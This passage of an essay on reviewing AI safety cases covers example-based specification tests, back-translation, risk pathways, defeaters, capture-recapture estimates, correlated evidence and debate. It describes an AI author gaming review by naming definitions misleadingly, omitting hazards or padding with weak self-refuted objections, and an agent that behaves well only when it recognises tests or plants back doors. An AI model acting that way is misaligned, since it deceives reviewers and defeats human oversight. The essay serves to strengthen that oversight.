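|---|---|---|---|
| workspace/notes.txt | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| customers/list.csv | No | Forbids | Forbids |
| workspace/../customers/list.csv | No | Allows | Forbids |
| workspace-old/keys.txt | No | Allows | Forbids |
| workspace/shortcut, a link to the customer list | No | Allows | Allows |

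The prefix version fails three of the five examples. The resolved version fails only the last one and would have seemed correct without it. Examples can reveal a mistake only if a person or program has included a case that exposes it.

AI systems can write many of the examples. Huang and colleagues had a language model propose wrong outputs with boundary and off-by-one errors, which a weak specification is likely to accept. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, break an English description into single requirements and record which requirement each example tests, so that a failure shows which clause to repair. When a draft specification passes every example, an AI system tries to write new ones that it fails. The correct outputs come from a reference program, which an AI may have written, so a mistake in that program could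 make a faithful specification look wrong.

People can help with this test because they can judge an example without reading formal logic. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A manager at the company who couldn't read the formal access claim could still say whether the agent should get the customer list through a shortcut.

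An author that knows the examples could write a specification that forbids exactly those paths, much as some models did when they listed the direction of each train. The company should therefore keep some examples secret and replace them when they leak. Secrecy doesn't help against filler, though, because the theorem about date stamps would pass any number of examples about dates.

### Back-translation

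Another way to check a formal claim is to have an AI system translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. This takes little effort, and a reader doesn't need to know the formal language. In Bloomfield's trial, back-translation exposed the 36 claims that had lost or changed their meaning.

Back-translation can hide an error made when the original text was formalised, because it starts from the formal claim and not from that text. For example, the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture" in Bloomfield's collection has no verb. Suppose the intended claim was that someone performed the assessment, but a model wrongly formalises it as a claim that the assessment is adequate. The back-translation will then state that the assessment is adequate. This matches the formal claim, and a reader may accept it as a natural completion of the original phrase.

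A loose back-translation can also hide a mistake. Without the word "every", the formal access claim might mean only that the program refuses at least one request outside the workspace. A model could still translate it back as "the program refuses file requests outside the workspace", which most people would read as the original claim. If back-translation hid an error in one in twenty of the 249 claims that seemed to keep their meaning, about 12 more of Bloomfield's claims would be wrong.

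An author under pressure to pass could use misleading names in its formal text. It might define "outside_workspace" to mean only that a path doesn't begin with the workspace's name. A model that reads the name but not the definition would translate the claim back as the company intended it. Replacing such names with neutral ones and including every definition in the translation would make this harder.

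A second, independent formalisation is a stronger check because it starts from the original English. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a formal specification of some eligibility rules and another writes a program that should follow them. The study also looks for programs that simply call the specification's own definition, since these pass verification without showing that the agents understood the rules the same way. Two agents can still share a misunderstanding, especially if they are copies of the same model.

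### What people still have to judge

Computers can do most of the repetitive work in these methods, but each method still requires a decision that depends on the system's purpose.

| Method | What a computer can do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity detection | Substitute constants and repeat the proof | Whether a trivial result is a problem |
| Mutation testing | Damage the program and repeat the proof | Which faults matter |
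| Proof cores | Find unused code and assumptions | Whether the claim should depend on them |
| Deletion tests | Remove claims from a formal argument | Whether the connecting rules are sound and free of padding |
| Statements fixed in advance | Check that the author left the statement unchanged | What the statement and its definitions should be |
| Examples | Propose cases and test the statement on them | Which results are right |
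| Back-translation | Translate in both directions | Whether the meaning is the same |

The methods work best on vacuous claims, weak specifications and unused claims. They are much less useful for a sound, strong claim that the argument uses but that matters little. For such a claim, a reviewer can try to describe an unsafe system in which it would still hold. This is easy for the access claim, because an agent could stay inside its folder and submit code with a hidden back door. An AI system could suggest more examples, but someone who knows the company has to judge how likely they are. If such cases account for most of the remaining risk, the access claim deserves only a short mention in the safety case, however many theorems support it.

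## Testing whether an argument covers the risks

Tests of individual claims cover only what the author wrote, so they can't reveal a hazard that the author left out. To find omissions, reviewers need an assessment of the risks that doesn't come from the safety case.

### Listing the risks before reading

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, then compare their analysis with the developer's. They call each route to harm a risk pathway. A system may cause harm directly, or it may weaken a safeguard and leave a later system to exploit the weakness. They also point out that an ordinary unreliable system can cause severe harm without any bad intent.

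A reviewer who has read a developer's list of risks tends to think only about the risks on it. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own view first, each working alone before the group meets, although they had already read DeepMind's safety case when they drew up their own pathways.

Reviewers at the company with the coding agent could begin by listing everything the agent can affect: the files it reads and changes, the code it submits, the network, and the tests that other people rely on. Suppose this gives them seven pathways. They then go through the drifted version of the safety case line by line and write each claim next to the pathway it addresses.

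| How the agent could do harm | What the safety case offers |
|---|---|
| It reads customer records outside the workspace | Forty theorems about the access-control program |
| It submits code with a hidden back door | A page on red-team runs, no proofs |
| It submits code with a serious but honest mistake | Nothing |
| It sends the workspace's contents over the network | Nothing |
| It uses a password left in a workspace file | Nothing |
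| It deletes the team's work | Nothing |
| It weakens the tests that would catch a later agent's harmful code | Nothing |

All the proofs are in one row. None covers the code that the agent submits, which the access-control program allows because submitting code is the agent's job. A back door in that code could even lead to the harm in the top row. The code may have access to customer records once the company runs it, even if the agent never did, and every theorem about the agent's own requests would still be true.

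A claim that fits none of the rows may be filler, or it may address a pathway that the reviewers missed, so they should check before dismissing it. The comparison shows only where the reviewers' list and the argument differ, so it can't reveal a pathway missing from both.

### Making the gaps explicit

Assurance 2.0, the framework that Barrett and colleagues used, requires authors to justify every step of an argument. Steps should be deductive, meaning that the narrower claims together imply the broader one. This is why the coding agent's safety case needs its completeness claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds that the author must also show that the argument considers the hazards in combination as well as singly. A stray password and a network connection might each be tolerable alone, but together they could let the coding agent log in to another server.

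The framework also separates measured claims from useful ones. A proof can support the measured claim that a program meets its specification, but the useful claim is that the agent cannot access customer records, and inferring the second from the first requires a separate justification. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to take such justifications from reusable theories, like those in Bloomfield's drafting tool. A theory of file access might state that a proof about an access-control program protects a set of files only if every request passes through the program and the program follows shortcuts to their targets. Experts would examine the theory once, and reviewers of each new safety case would check whether the theory's conditions hold.

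Reviewers record their doubts as defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that the red team tried only short tasks. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log in which the agent opened the customer list. A claim counts as unsupported until someone answers every defeater against it, even if the argument for it includes many theorems.

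Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, and note that a counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues wrote three. In one, they argue that tests of a product cannot justify a high-stakes decision without evidence about the organisation that built it.

Assurance 2.0 can also calculate a numerical confidence, but this number is a poor guide to coverage. In the simplest version, confidence in the conclusion is the product of confidence in the claims beneath it. If the company is 95% confident in each of its three claims, its confidence in the conclusion is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. If it deletes the red-team claim, the result rises to about 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this effect but reply that the shortened argument is no longer deductive unless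 the deleted part was redundant, so someone has to repair it and reassess what remains. A company that rewarded an AI author for the number alone would give it an incentive to leave hazards out.

### Defeaters from AI systems

An AI system can propose defeaters in seconds. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested how many human-written defeaters GPT-3.5 could also find. The test used 61 claims and 103 defeaters from a safety case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, plus six claims and 20 defeaters about a small drone's battery. GPT-3.5 received one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. Two researchers judged whether its answers matched each human-written defeater completely, partly or not at all.

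The model completely matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 (fewer than 15%), and tended to miss those that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider relied on the loss of a 10 MHz signal to trigger a beam shutdown. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might mislead the system, but the model did not raise this question. For the drone, the model also suggested five plausible defeaters that were not on the human list, including bird attacks, which do happen.

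These scores are weak evidence of whether the model can spot missing claims, because it only had to find problems with claims it was given. Partial matches may also make the result look better than it is, since a general worry about sensors can partly match a precise one. And the score counts the defeaters identified by humans that the model also found, but not the useless ones it added, such as doubts about the budget.

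Viger describes a different way of scoring defeaters, based on whether they explain what the flaw is, where it lies and why it matters. About 52% of 171 AI-written defeaters gave concrete information on all three, and only about 5% could not be repaired. When practitioners used the tool, they and the model each found some defeaters that the other had missed.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) re-examined two experts' scores for the parts of these defeaters, which ran from 0 for a missing part to 2 for a specific and reasonable one. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from –0.02 to 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance. When rating the explanations of why the flaw mattered in a car's cruise control, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters. Kappa tends to be low when one score makes up most of the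 ratings, as it did here, but 56% agreement is still poor on a three-point scale.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the experts' scores. It treats similarity between a defeater's text and the safety case's text as one sign of relevance, which could work badly for omissions. A defeater about network access has little in common with a safety case about file paths because the author left the subject out. Scoring defeaters by where the flaw lies has a similar weakness, since a missing hazard has no location in the argument. An explicit completeness claim solves this problem because the critic can cite that claim as the location of the flaw.

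Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in an argument should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters addressed. An AI author could exploit this by raising forty weak objections to its own access-control theorems and refuting them all. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that poor records let people game an audit and project false confidence. After reviewing 46 papers, they recommend recording how each defeater was found, how severe it is, what risk remains after the response, and, if it was rejected, why. Such records would let a reviewer see that all forty objections concerned the same small program.

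### Estimating what nobody found

After two reviewers have listed defeaters separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has tags. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ defeaters and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

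$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defeaters, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's list, so presumably found half of all the defeaters. If the 15 they found are half, the total is 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain unseen.

This reasoning works only if the reviewers search independently. If they think alike, they might share 14 defeaters instead of 10. The estimate then falls to about 21, the number they found between them, so nothing seems to be missing even though the real total could still be 30 or more. If the reviewers divide the safety case between them, the estimate is too high, because they share few defeaters even if they find nearly all of them.

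Bloomfield tried the method on defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro had found in an engineering project's report. He estimated a total of about 70 defeaters using the full lists, and about 30 using only the 20 most important. He called the figures "not meaningful" and offered them only as a hint of how the approach might work. The two models have similar training data, so their lists are not independent. Both lists also omitted the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they included its general class.

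His comparison also shows that it can be hard to decide when two defeaters are the same. One defeater from ChatGPT was that models of a system can be too abstract and hide real defects. One from Gemini Pro made the same point about a particular model in the project. Counting four such pairs as matches would raise the overlap from 10 to 14, which would reduce the estimated number of unseen defeaters in the example from five to about zero.

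The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two reviewers who searched the whole safety case found mostly different problems, many others probably remain. If they found the same ones, either they have found nearly everything or they share blind spots, and the formula gives the same estimate in both cases.

### Many results, one assumption

An argument can also look better supported than it is when its evidence rests on a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that an AI system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

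Suppose the company runs ten red-team tests, and a safe agent passes every one. An unsafe agent that can't tell a test from real work passes each test 5% of the time. One that can tell will behave well and pass them all. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that an unsafe agent could tell. One pass then multiplies the odds of safety by

$$\frac{1}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} \approx 6.9$$

One pass multiplies the odds of safety by 6.9, and ten passes multiply them by about 10. If confidence starts at 90%, the first pass raises it to 98.4%, and the other nine together add half a percentage point. Someone who treated the tests as independent would raise 6.9 to the tenth power and conclude that the evidence favoured safety by more than 200 million to one.

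Proofs can overlap in the same way. If all forty theorems assume a file system without shortcuts, one shortcut on the real server could undermine every theorem about which files the agent can reach.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of a model share their weights and training. Human reviewers also share biases, and researchers in a field share methods. Some dependencies appear only among three or more results, so checking every pair would not reveal them. They are also harder to find in a larger body of evidence.

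One remedy is to look for different kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show that, once some evidence is in, a further result helps most if it would be surprising unless the claim were true. After an agent has passed ten red-team tests, another pass would be expected even if the agent were unsafe, and a hundred more would hardly change the odds that it is safe. Inspecting code the agent submitted during real work could help more. If engineers would find a back door half the time when the agent was unsafe, a clean inspection would double the odds that it is safe.

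Another is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. In the company's network, arrows would run from two facts, whether the agent is safe and whether it recognises tests, to all ten test results. The calculation would then give 10 instead of 200 million.

The tables are hard to fill in. The strength of the evidence from the ten passes can never exceed 1 divided by the chance that an unsafe agent recognises tests. That limit is 100 if the chance is 1%, but only about 3.3 if it is 30%, and passing the tests doesn't help show which figure is right. A result that depends on ten yes-or-no facts may need 1,024 separate probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is seldom credible that anyone could supply them all, and mostly recommend trying a range of values to see which ones matter. Trying different values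 still misses any shared assumption that nobody has noticed, because it would not be in the diagram.

### Debate as a form of review

Two AI systems could also debate a safety case before a human judge, with one defending it and the other attacking it. The debaters usually narrow one disputed point to a question small enough for the judge to settle, so the judge does not have to read everything.

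Whether an opponent can win by pointing to an omission depends on the question being debated. If the question is whether the safety case contains any false statement, the opponent can attack the claim that the list of harms is complete. But an author who expected this would delete that claim, leaving forty true theorems and no false statement to attack. Buhl and colleagues suggest asking both whether a paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative about the original question. They concede that debate on such questions might miss true but subtly misleading claims.

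The company would do better to ask whether the agent has a realistic way to do serious harm that the safety case does not address. The opponent could then win with a single example, such as the password left in the workspace, because one missing pathway is enough to refute a claim of completeness. This suits debate well, since the judge would have to assess only that example.

The judge still has to decide what is realistic. An opponent can always invent another far-fetched pathway, and a judge who has rejected twenty of them may reject a realistic one. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but mistakes that judges share would not, and the debaters would learn to exploit them. If both debaters are copies of one model, both may overlook a pathway that the argument leaves out.

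Buhl and colleagues discuss two ways a bad argument could survive debate. The first is obfuscation, where the argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a practical amount of computation. To address this, they consider a newer form of debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, with rewards meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. This works only if small changes in the estimates do not change the answer. The second is a word that changes meaning between parts, which the newer form of debate may not catch. For example, "workspace" might mean a single folder in one part and everything the folder links to in another.

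Overlapping evidence is even harder to handle with debate, since Bowkis and colleagues see no good way for debate to recombine results that depend on one another. Each of the ten red-team tests could hold up in its own debate without the judge ever learning that they all share an assumption. An opponent could point out the shared assumption if the debate were about the tests as a group, but the judge would then face the same unknown probabilities as someone building a Bayesian network.

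Buhl and colleagues report that, in experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when there was little or no such gap. An AI system that has read all the company's code knows things that the judge doesn't, but the judge may be the one who knows that engineers tend to leave passwords in their files.

### The reviewer's time

All these methods take up reviewers' limited time. Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of AI-written research to pressure reviewers to work quickly, which makes them more likely to miss errors. Automated criticism can add to their work. After his trial with the two models, Bloomfield warned that lists of defeaters can overwhelm a reviewer and displace actual thinking, and he found generating them "somewhat addictive".

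A company can limit this by allotting review time by pathway instead of by page. With twenty hours and seven pathways, an equal split would give each almost three hours. The author could add another forty theorems about file access without reducing the time spent reviewing the network or the submitted code. Severe or likely pathways should get more than an equal share, but the reviewers would set those shares before seeing how much the author had written about each pathway.

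Comparing the pathways before checking any proofs also helps. Barrett and colleagues say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected DeepMind's safety case early and asked for the missing risk analysis before spending more time on the case. If the company returned any safety case with five empty rows, adding theorems would not help its author. But the author might put a sentence in each row, so reviewers would still have to judge whether each sentence is relevant.

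Reviewers can also overestimate how much they have understood. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A fluent, well-organised safety case could encourage this illusion. Proofs don't remove the problem, because someone still has to know whether the models behind them apply. Bloomfield proposes "designed friction", meaning pauses and prompts that make reviewers question complex reasoning. Reviewers might have to retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or defend it without the AI system's help.

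Bloomfield also suggests testing reviewers with plausible but flawed arguments. The company could adapt this to omissions by removing known hazards from old safety cases and counting how many its reviewers notice are missing. If they noticed only three of ten, the company would have little reason to believe a new safety case was complete just because they found nothing missing. The test would overestimate the reviewers' ability if the removed hazards were easier to think of than the ones an AI author had left out.
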